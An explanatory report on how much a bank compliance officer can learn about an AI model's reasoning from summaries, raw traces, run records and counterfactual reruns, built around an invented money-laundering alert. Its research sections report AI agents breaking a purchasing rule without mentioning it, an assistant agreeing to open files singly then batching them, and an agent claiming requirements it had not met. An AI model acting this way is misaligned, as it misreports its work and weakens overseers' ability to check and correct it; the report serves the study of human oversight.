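| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversight by competent people who can interpret and override outputs | Yes, from December 2027 for credit scoring | Explanation to support the review; provenance to show that it happened |
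| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, with an arguable starting date | Provenance and explanation |
| Consumer Credit Directive | A clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, and human review | Yes, through national law from November 2026 | Explanation |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Yes | A faithful explanation, possibly counterfactual |
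| "Reconstructibility" (AEPROSER) | The chain from data to accountable decision-makers | No | Provenance, extended to the bank's governance |

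## What an AI summary keeps and loses

The officer may have read only the summary's six sentences before she closed the March alert. What she could learn from them about the customer or the model's reasoning depends on what the summary kept.

### Source summaries and reasoning summaries

The six sentences are a source summary because they condense the customer's file. If the model generated a trace, the bank's software could have displayed a reasoning summary too, such as "I compared the payments with last year's, verified the senders and concluded that the activity is seasonal."

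The source summary is evidence about the customer, and the officer can check it against the file. The reasoning summary is evidence of what the trace contained, so she would need the trace to check it. "Verified the senders" suggests that the trace included some text about the senders, but it doesn't establish that they are old customers or that they affected the recommendation.

False statements are easier to find than omissions. The officer can check a statement against one page of the file, which a citation may help her find, but to find an omission she has to read the whole file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Suppose the file also showed that two of the nine retailers had changed their bank details in February, and the summary left this out. Every sentence in the summary could still be true, and she might check them all without learning of the change.

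### Four levels of access

Li, Ma and colleagues distinguish four "access tiers", ordered by how close the material is to the model's computation:

| Tier | What a person can examine | In the bank |
|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | Activations, features and the causal paths between them | Nothing, if the bank rents a hosted model |
| II. Raw reasoning trace | The tokens generated before the answer | The model's working notes on the wholesaler |
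| III. Processed trace | A summarised, filtered or compressed version released in place of the trace | The provider's reasoning summary |
| IV. User-facing explanation | The explanation in an interface or report | The reason on the officer's screen |

Material can drop out between any two tiers, and distortions can enter. In an invented example, the raw trace on the March alert might read:

> All nine payments are just under €10,000, so this could be splitting. Payments rose last March too, but one earlier year is weak evidence. Two of the retailers changed their bank details in February. Somebody else could be using their names, but I can't tell from the file. The names match, so I'll go with seasonal trade.

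The provider's summary might then be the sentence quoted earlier, "I compared the payments with last year's, verified the senders and concluded that the activity is seasonal." The officer's screen might show only "The pattern fits seasonal trade."

The provider's summary omits the hedge about having only one earlier year and the question about the bank details. It adds the word "verified", although the trace records only that the names matched. It also leaves out the hesitation and changes of direction, so the reasoning seems to lead directly from evidence to conclusion. Li, Ma and colleagues warn that a summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which a reader needs to judge how confident the reasoning was, and may add unsupported claims or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The text on the screen can differ even more from the trace, because its designers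 may care more about clarity, company policy or persuasion than about accuracy to the trace.

The abandoned question would have helped the officer most, because it would have given her something to look up. It may have had no effect on the recommendation, in which case a summariser that keeps only the steps leading to the conclusion would be right to drop it.

The trace can also differ from the computation before anybody summarises it. Li, Ma and colleagues had data only on the computation and the raw trace. They describe how summarising may change a trace but didn't measure how often it does, and they leave the gaps between the other tiers to future work.

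### The data processing inequality

Information theory sets a limit on what a reasoning summary can contain. Let C be the model's computation, T the trace and S a summary that software makes from the trace alone. Then:

I(C; S) ≤ I(C; T)

The mutual information I(C; S) between the computation C and the summary S is the average amount by which reading the summary reduces a person's uncertainty about the computation. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Rewriting a text can lose information about where it came from but can't create any, a result called the data processing inequality.

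Suppose a model closes alerts like this one for one of four equally likely reasons: payments also rose last spring, the senders are familiar, the bank closed an earlier alert, or the model misread €9,400 as €940. The officer could identify the reason with two yes-or-no questions, so the officer is missing 2 bits of information. Suppose also that the trace always reveals the reason. The summariser writes "the amounts are small" when the model misread the amount, and "consistent with the customer's normal business" in the other three cases.

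In a quarter of cases, the officer reads "the amounts are small" and knows the reason. In the other three quarters, three reasons remain, which leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty:

information in the summary = 2 − (¾ × 1.585 + ¼ × 0) ≈ 0.81 bits

chance of guessing the reason = ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = ½

With the trace she would always be right, and with neither text she would be right a quarter of the time.

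A different summariser might use one phrase for two of the reasons and another for the remaining two. Its summary would carry 1 bit, yet her best guess would still be right only half the time. The summary would be less useful to her, because it would use the same phrase for the misread amounts as for a sensible reason. She can't tell from the number of bits whether a summary keeps the distinction she needs.

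The trace may have lost information before it is summarised. If it mentions seasonal trade both when the reason was last spring's payments and when the reason was the familiar senders, it carries 1.5 bits, and no summary of it can carry more. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a more serious loss, in which information travels directly from the prompt to the answer, bypassing the trace. The paper calls a trace "complete" if the prompt adds almost nothing to what someone who has read the trace can predict about the answer. If a manager's note in the file changed the recommendation and the trace never mentioned it, the trace is incomplete, and a summariser that reads only the trace can't recover the note.

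A trace can also contain all the information relevant to the answer even though the model didn't rely on it, so even a perfect summary of that trace may describe considerations that didn't affect the answer.

The inequality applies only to summaries made from the trace alone. If the summariser also read the file, it could mention the changed bank details even if they had not affected the model's output. The officer would learn something about the customer, but she might wrongly conclude that the change had affected the output.

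Even so, the trace is not always the better choice for her. OpenAI says its models' reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A trace of 20,000 tokens, or roughly 15,000 English words, would take her about an hour to read. If she has two minutes, she will read only the opening paragraphs, which may just restate the task, whereas the summary in the example would give her 0.81 bits. The inequality concerns the information a text contains, but a reader with little time uses only part of it.

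In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) study language models that monitor other models' traces. They separate two reasons why a real monitor does worse than an ideal one reading the same trace. An "information gap" arises when the monitor can't work out from the trace what the model will do. An "elicitation error" arises when the monitor would misjudge the output even if it knew exactly what the output was. Similarly, the officer might get lost in a long trace full of abbreviations, or she might follow it easily but fail to recognise split payments as a sign of money laundering. A clear summary can help only with the first problem.

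### What providers show instead of the trace

A bank that rents a model from one of the large American providers usually gets, at best, a processed version of the model's reasoning trace. OpenAI doesn't expose the raw reasoning of its hosted models, and it provides a summary only if developers request one. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing reasoning only in summarised form.

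*Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, states that a separate model summarises the answering model's reasoning and that no setting returns the raw trace. On newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the summary is off by default, so a bank's software receives an empty field unless its developers change the setting. Anthropic states that summarising preserves the key ideas and prevents misuse. A customer can't check whether the summary kept the key ideas, because she never sees the raw trace.

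OpenAI's guide refers to "summarizers" with settings such as "concise" and "detailed", which suggests that a separate component writes the summaries there too. Google lets developers switch on "thought summaries", which it describes as summarised versions of the model's raw thoughts. Neither description identifies which model writes the summaries.

In a sample from OpenAI's guide, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer is one short sentence naming Paris. The summary is much longer. It describes the question as straightforward, notes that Paris is known for its history, art and culture, includes the idea of adding "just a hint of that charm" and ends with a decision to answer directly. It reads like a person's account of their own thinking, but a reader can't tell whether the thought about charm was in the trace or the summariser added it.

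Anthropic used to show more of its models' thinking. According to its *extended thinking* documentation as of October 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full thinking, while customers who needed the full text from Claude 4 models had to contact the sales team. In summaries from Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, so a reader could give too much weight to whatever came up first.

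The summariser can change while the main model stays the same. Amazon Web Services, which resells Claude models, warns in *Extended thinking* that the summariser's prompt "is subject to change". If the reasoning summaries of a bank's alerts stopped mentioning doubts in June, the model might have become more confident, or somebody might have rewritten the summariser's instructions. To find out which happened, the bank would need the summariser's version and prompt in its run record, and it can log them only if the provider discloses them.

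Sometimes there is no summary at all. Google warns developers in its Japanese-language guide, *Gemini の思考* ("Thinking in Gemini"), that reasoning blocks may have an empty or missing summary, for example when the content is an image. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, users complained of missing summaries from o3, an older model. Someone, apparently from OpenAI staff, replied that this was known and expected under some conditions, particularly when the request included tools. An agent that searches a bank's payment records uses tools, so an auditor who finds an empty summary field shouldn't conclude that the model did no reasoning.

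OpenAI tells customers how many reasoning tokens the model used for each response. If the model used 6,000 tokens and the summary has 150, the officer knows that the summary is one-fortieth as long as the reasoning, but not what it left out. OpenAI and Anthropic can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which the bank could store but not read. The encrypted text is provided so that the customer's software can send it back when the conversation continues.

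Open models avoid the problem. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host gpt-oss, a model with public weights, to return the raw trace unless the user declines it. A bank that ran such a model itself could log every raw trace and show the officer a shorter version, and the auditor could then compare the two.

### Reasons given for breaking a purchasing rule

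Researchers can measure how often a stated reason leaves out something important when they already know what it should mention. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve models as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. An employee wanted toner cartridges, and the assistant had to recommend one of five vendors. Its instructions included an environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. The strictest wording required a vendor certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The two certified vendors charged at least $5,200, while the other three charged between $2,800 and $3,100, delivered faster and offered better quality.

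The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the size of the fine and the pressure on the assistant. They ran each combination 25 times and counted any recommendation of an uncertified vendor as a violation. A language model then sorted the reasons that the assistant gave for each violation into four classes:

- Overridden: the reply acknowledges the rule and argues for going against it.
- Mentioned: the reply names the rule but doesn't address the conflict.
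- Silent: the reply argues from price, quality or delivery and never refers to the rule.
- Policy cited: the reply refers to a company instruction to obey the law, which the researchers had added in some trials.

Of 6,743 violations, 96.0% brought up the rule in the stated reasons and 4.0%, or about 270, were silent. Where the assistant broke the rule despite the company instruction, it cited that instruction in only 3.3% of cases. Okamoto and colleagues break down the classes by model and by type of trial. The lowest and highest shares among the models were:

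| Class | No added pressure | Pressure, no company instruction | Pressure, with company instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 46–86% | 78–95% | 60–98% |
| Mentioned | 4–46% | 5–19% | 2–31% |
| Silent | 7–27% | 0–5% | 0–8% |
| Policy cited | – | – | 0–9% |

The overall figure is 4.0%, but without added pressure every model was silent in at least 7% of its violations, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash was silent in 27%. Silence was rarer under pressure, perhaps because an employee who argues about a rule brings it into the conversation and the assistant responds. Nobody argues with the model over a routine bank alert, so the higher figures are probably the better guide for the compliance officer.

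A model that follows rules well may still break some without disclosing it. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash ranked second and fourth for compliance but had the highest overall shares of silent violations, at 7.4% and 6.6%. Llama 4 Maverick ranked third for compliance and had the lowest share, at 1.6%.

The 96.0% also doesn't measure faithfulness, because the classes record whether a reply mentions the rule, not whether it names the pressure that led to the violation. Deadlines were the most effective pressure. With a neutrally worded rule, a small fine and no company instruction, an urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models. A reply that said the certified vendors were too expensive would count as "overridden" even if the deadline had caused the violation.

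The 3.3% is less alarming than it looks. The instruction failed to stop the violation in these cases, so there is little reason to expect the assistant to cite it when explaining its choice. An auditor would still want to know that the model disobeyed an instruction to follow the law, and nearly all of these replies leave this out.

The study tested full replies, and summarising them could only remove mentions of the rule or add unsupported ones. If a summariser dropped one in ten mentions, the share of violations in which a reader could see the rule mentioned would fall from 96.0% to 86.4%. Okamoto and colleagues knew which rule to look for because they had written it, but an officer reading a bank file may not know which rule or fact is missing.

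### AI and human summaries of documents

In 2023, Pu and colleagues found that people preferred AI-written summaries to human-written ones, and concluded that little was left for summarisation research to do. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They argue that an overall preference mixes up fluent writing with useful content, so they asked for separate scores.

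The study compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on five collections of material, one of them European Union legal texts. Three paid raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. In this field, "faithfulness" means agreement with the source document, not with the model's computation.

The human summaries scored higher than the models' on faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points depending on the model. GPT's and Claude's summaries scored higher than the human ones on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. Raters ranked the human summary above the model's overall in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Language models acting as judges also favoured the human summaries, although Liu and colleagues excluded each model's judgements of its own work.

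This combination is bad for a reader in a hurry, who notices coherence immediately but has to know the source to notice missing content. However, the differences in ratings are fractions of a point, and the raters were crowd workers, not lawyers or bank investigators. An expert might have found more omissions or cared about different ones.

Liu and colleagues also split the summaries into claims and used four automated methods to check these against outside sources. Human summaries scored higher on average by 0.04 to 0.13. The researchers used outside sources because human writers often add correct background that isn't in the document, which a strict comparison with the document would count as an error. For a bank file, the strict comparison is better. If a summary includes a true statement about the furniture trade that isn't in the file, the officer could wrongly think the customer supplied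 evidence of it. When Liu and colleagues ran the strict comparison, human summaries scored below the models' average only on the science news collection, not on the legal texts.

The models also compressed the material less than human writers did and kept closer to the order of the source, which the human writers reorganised. Documents in a case file are often ordered only by when they arrived. An investigator might put the changed bank details next to the payments they affect, but a summary that follows the file's order could leave them several sentences apart.

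The legal texts are the closest of the five collections to regulatory work, but a statute differs from fourteen months of transactions, in which one odd payment may matter more than all the ordinary ones. A bank can measure omissions on its own closed cases. Experienced officers would list the facts in each file that should affect the decision, without seeing the AI summary, and someone else would count how many of them the summary contains. If 50 files yielded 300 such facts, the summaries might contain 270, or 90%. The bank would also have to check which 30 were missing, because a model that dropped 30 account-opening dates would be far safer to use than one that dropped 30 changes of bank details.

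## How much reasoning a professional reader can recover

Even a summary that kept every important fact in the file would leave the officer to work out which of those facts led to the recommendation. When researchers tested people on this kind of task, readers did little better than guessing, even with a full reasoning trace, easy problems and time to think. People who check an AI agent's finished work do better, but they are often most confident when they have missed something.

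### Which sentence led to which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 university graduates the traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had written while correctly solving 15 school arithmetic problems. Each of the 50 questions showed a trace up to a "target" sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the one whose removal would have made the model write a very different target sentence. Removing any of the other three would have changed little. As a hint, participants saw how the altered target sentence would begin, and the better scorers earned a bonus.

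The 80 participants were right 29.0% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. The best participant scored 48%. A background in science or engineering, experience with AI, and extra time on a question each made no measurable difference.

Combining the participants' answers helped only a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct 40% of the time. The abstract gives this figure as 42%, but the results section gives 40%, and 42% of 25 is not a whole number. The most popular choice was also correct on 40% of all 50 questions, so answers with strong agreement were no more likely to be correct.

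Readers scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that readers' intuitions about that model's traces tended to mislead them.

In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct earlier sentence to connect it with was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though most people would probably choose the one that gives the distance. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began to discuss what it should find first.

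### Deletion as a test of dependence

To find the correct answers, Levy and colleagues deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest and had the model write the target sentence again at temperature zero. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were. The researchers used only cases in which the sentence had changed almost completely or hardly at all.

This method underestimates the influence of information that appears more than once. The 60 metres are also in the problem, so the model can still find them after someone deletes the sentence that repeats them. The test then counts that sentence as irrelevant, even if the model normally uses it. It identifies only the sentences the model needs, which are a subset of those it uses.

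A different next sentence also doesn't have to mean different reasoning. Without "let me break this down", the model might announce its plan first and mention the 60 metres a sentence later. The researchers compared only the target sentence, not the final answer. At temperature zero, a tiny shift in probability can also change the model's opening word, so a deletion with little influence can look decisive. Sampling each version many times would show how large the effect was. The test also had to leave out the sentence directly before the target, where a reader would often look first for a connection, because a model that loses its last sentence usually writes it again.

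Even so, the instructions stated exactly what the test measured, and participants still couldn't predict what the model would write when a sentence was missing. They may nevertheless have understood the arithmetic and been able to judge which facts determined the final answer. For a trace of the March alert, it would be more useful to delete the remark about last year's payments and count how often the recommendation changed.

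### Reasoning text as stored state

A later paper, *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), explains how a trace can help a model reach the right answer without describing how it got there. It compares the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, her memory resets to what it was when she came in. In each interval, she can read the board and add one word. She would write down whatever she needed to continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out any calculation she could finish within ten seconds. A visitor who read the board afterwards would see her notes but not most of her work.

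A language model generates text in a similar cycle:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

S(k) is the text after k steps, beginning with the prompt. M is one pass through the network, including the choice of a token, and ⊕ adds that token to the end. The text carries everything from one pass to the next, because the network can recompute any earlier activations from it. Levy and colleagues therefore call the text the "state" of the computation, meaning the information the process needs to continue. A log, by contrast, records what has already happened.

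They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from all the earlier ones:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

If the program writes down each result and rereads the list before the next step, it needs every number on the list, but the list shows none of the multiplication. Another program could work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second. A third could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one, so that its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. A reader who assumed those were the actual results would be wrong about all of them, although the program would still get the right answer.

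Levy and colleagues conclude that readers wrongly assume that a trace is complete and that its words mean the same to the model as to them. There is good evidence that the first assumption is wrong, including the planted-hint tests, in which models often failed to mention what had changed their answers. The argument against the second shows that a model could use a private code, but not that models do so in ordinary work. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, traces helped predict the models' next answers, which they shouldn't have done if their words had lost their usual meaning altogether.

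The officer can therefore read a trace as working notes. If it records that two retailers changed their bank details, the model could use that information in every later step, but she can't tell from the trace's remark how much difference the information made.

### Checking an agent's work

An agent's trace also lists its actions, such as searches and page visits, which a person can compare with the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

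In the first study, participants ran tasks themselves and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong figure. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, which only three participants noticed.

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so in the second study the researchers tried three shorter formats: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

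Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A list of sensible steps doesn't show whether the agent carried them out properly. The March summary could mislead the officer in the same way, because comparing the payments with last year's and looking up the senders is what she would have done herself.

In the last study, the researchers compared the ordinary display with a new design that added the specification to the full trace and linked the two. People who found an error did so faster with the new design, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% with the old one, a difference that means little with twelve participants. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, but the new one made them more confident in those mistakes, with an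 average rating of 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly claimed to have met it. Bank software that put a tick next to "senders verified" would make a false match look just as certain.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence when they planted errors in a coding agent's work. Their 36 participants all knew at least basic Python. Some of the errors were "silent", meaning the program still passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round. After seeing how their first three programs had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second. When they missed a silent error and rated their confidence,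 they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes on the others. Fixing an error also takes time, so this difference doesn't prove that slower checking works better. Skill made a clearer difference, with beginners resolving 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

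Seeing an obvious error seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the task immediately before contained an obvious error, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the possibility should worry a bank whose summaries are usually right, because its officers may go weeks without seeing an obvious mistake.

### Confirmation bias

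*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people in the position of an officer who reads a model's recommendation before opening the file and knows that the model is usually right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They gave a first answer, questioned an older OpenAI model and could then change their answer. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on three of each person's four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers.

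Each participant had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases (37.5%), worse than a coin toss. In 20 of the 72, the model had argued for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them, so careful questioning sometimes recovers the right answer.

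Half the participants read an argument for each answer before they talked to the model. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not reliably improve their accuracy overall. In the second study, people checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching online, and one group also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

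An officer who checks "The pattern fits seasonal trade" against the wholesaler's file could easily have the same experience, because fourteen months of transactions will nearly always contain something that fits.

Unlike most of these participants, she has knowledge the model lacks. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that the people working with the model had probably succeeded partly because they had such knowledge. An officer who has seen criminals pay through accounts in the names of real shops would go straight to the changed bank details.

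### Claims about procedure

Summaries may also describe how the model did the work. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open fifty files one at a time. The assistant agrees, then processes all fifty in a single call. In 60 test sessions without further emphasis on the instruction, none of the six models opened the files individually.

Shin asked ten people without special expertise to judge from the text alone whether the assistant had followed its instructions in 29 pairs of sessions. Shin excluded one person who had seen information about the tool calls. The majority of the remaining nine recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the assistant had complied. Software that read the tool-call log was right at least 95% of the time.

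This is weak evidence, because there were few raters and none was an auditor. A score of 0 out of 15 is also worse than guessing would normally produce, so the raters may have favoured a different answer rather than simply lacked information. Shin uses the data processing inequality to argue that no reader could reliably detect the difference from text, although some texts do reveal how the work was done. Even without that argument, the officer can see that "All nine senders are retailers that have paid the customer before" implies a search, and that the run record will show whether it took place.

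### Legal experts and a refused loan

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with the participants closest to a bank's compliance department. The researchers contacted about thirty experts on AI and European data protection law. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts played the part of a bank's internal legal consultant and assessed the explanations that the bank would send to a customer after a model refused their loan application.

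Every expert saw a chart of the features that mattered most across all applicants. Each also saw two explanations of the individual decision, drawn from three types: a chart of Shapley values, a table of changed applications that the model would have approved, and a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different result. They assessed these for one customer the model had correctly classified as high-risk and another it had wrongly refused.

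The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the General Data Protection Regulation. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help the customer exercise her rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

The nine experts gave similar answers about the correct refusal and the mistaken one. The sample is too small to prove that such explanations hide mistakes, but the result isn't surprising, because the explanations describe how the model arrived at a refusal and contain no evidence of whether the customer would have repaid the loan. The study measured the experts' opinions of the explanations and didn't test whether they could use them to predict the model's next decision.

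### How far the results carry over

None of these experiments measured how much of a model's reasoning a compliance officer recovers from an AI summary. The 29% figure is the hardest to apply to her because it comes from arithmetic traces and a question about the next sentence, whereas she wants to know which of a few facts led to a recommendation. Her question may be easier, but she usually has no trace to help her answer it.

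The overconfidence is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in web searches and programming, and people in Recchia and colleagues' second study grew surer of wrong answers too. A bank shouldn't take an officer's confidence as evidence that she has checked a summary properly. But it can expect expertise to help. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues discuss, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the people alone were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either. Whether a bank's officers are more accurate than the AI depends on the bank and the type of alert.

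Working conditions differ too. Half the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study were wrong, and participants had five minutes for each. Officers may see far fewer mistakes and have less time to find them, and both could make their checks less effective than the participants'.

A bank could directly measure how much of the model's reasoning its officers can recover by adapting the test of counterfactual simulatability. The bank would select 100 closed alerts, change one fact in each file and run the model again. Officers would then predict whether the recommendation had changed. For half the alerts they would see the original recommendation and summary, and for the rest only the recommendation. The difference in accuracy would show how much the summary helped, and the bank could also see which changes surprised the officers most.

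### The March alert at five levels of access

How much the officer can find out also depends on what she can examine. Suppose again that two of the nine retailers changed their bank details in February and the summary leaves this out. The times, costs and results below are invented.

With only the six sentences, she needs about two minutes. The summary doesn't mention that the average transfer was €9,400, just under €10,000, but she can work this out by dividing €84,600 by nine. She knows what the model recommended and that it gave seasonal trade as the reason. She can't tell whether anything in the summary is true. The summary also mentions the familiar senders and the earlier closed alert, but she has to guess whether either affected the recommendation.

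Reading the source documents takes her half an hour. She can confirm the total and the dates, see that payments also rose last March, and find earlier payments under the same nine names. She will discover the changed bank details only if she reads beyond the facts in the summary. Either way, she learns about the customer but not whether the model used the bank details.

Reading the run record, if the bank has kept one, takes the officer another hour, and she may need help from a colleague in the technical department. The record shows the exact text that the model received. Suppose the bank's software had shortened the file to fit a length limit and cut out the changes of bank details. Those changes then can't have influenced the model's output, which is the first definite thing the officer learns about its reasons. A run record can rule out an influence in this way, but it can't confirm one.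 The record also contains the response to the sender search, which compared names and not account numbers, so the statement that all nine had paid before is weaker than it sounded.

To find out what the model responds to, an analyst can run altered versions of the file, 30 times each:

| Version of the file | Runs that recommended "close" |
|---|---|
| Original | 27 of 30 |
| Without last spring's rise in payments | 25 of 30 |
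| With nine unfamiliar senders | 24 of 30 |
| With both of these changes | 6 of 30 |
| Original, with the changed bank details put back | 26 of 30 |

Thirty runs give only a rough estimate, so the differences between 27, 26, 25 and 24 could easily be chance, but the fall to 6 could not. Either last spring's payments or the familiar senders alone were usually enough for the model to recommend closing the alert, so "The pattern fits seasonal trade" was at best half of the explanation. An analyst who had removed only last spring's payments would have concluded that they didn't matter. The last row is the most worrying for the bank because the model would probably have recommended closing the alert even if it had seen the changed bank details, so a longer length limit wouldn't solve the problem.

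These 150 runs might cost a few dollars in computing and take half a day of the analyst's time, but they require that the bank can still run the March version of the model. They show how that version tends to treat this file, but not which of the two facts had more influence on the summary in the single run that produced it, or how the model would treat a customer in another trade.

Specialists could learn more by examining the model's internals, but only if the bank runs an open model or the provider cooperates. They could look for features that respond to split payments, suppress those features and see whether "close" becomes more common. They might find that the model had represented the payments as suspicious without this appearing in its written output, which none of the other levels could reveal. The work could take weeks, and the specialists could still mislabel a feature. No bank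 would pay for this to settle one alert, but one might if it found that the model had overlooked changed bank details in hundreds of files and that rewriting the instruction could not fix the problem.

### The model's reasons and the officer's grounds

The officer could justify closing the alert without any of the last three levels. After reading the file, she could ask the wholesaler for the invoices and delivery notes for the nine payments. If the furniture went to the retailers' usual addresses and the amounts matched, she would have good grounds for her decision but would have recovered none of the model's reasons. The analyst's 150 runs explain the recommendation fairly well but add no evidence about the wholesaler.

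The officer's grounds are independent of the model only if she doesn't start from its conclusion. Someone who has read the recommendation to close the alert and then looks for supporting documents will probably find some, as participants in Recchia and colleagues' second study did online. She could look at the nine transfers and write down what would make her escalate the alert before reading the summary. The evidence that this would help is indirect. Considering arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, but it didn't clearly improve their accuracy overall. It would also take up some of the time that the summary was meant to save.

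For one customer, that time is better spent on the file and the invoices than on the model. The model's reasons are more useful when the bank decides whether to let the same software make recommendations on the next 5,000 alerts, because it then needs to know which facts the software overlooks.

The auditor who reviews the case a year later will depend on what the officer wrote down in March. If her case note lists the invoices and explains the changed bank details, he can judge her decision without knowing anything about the model. If it only repeats the model's explanation that the pattern fits seasonal trade, he can't tell whether she had any grounds of her own.
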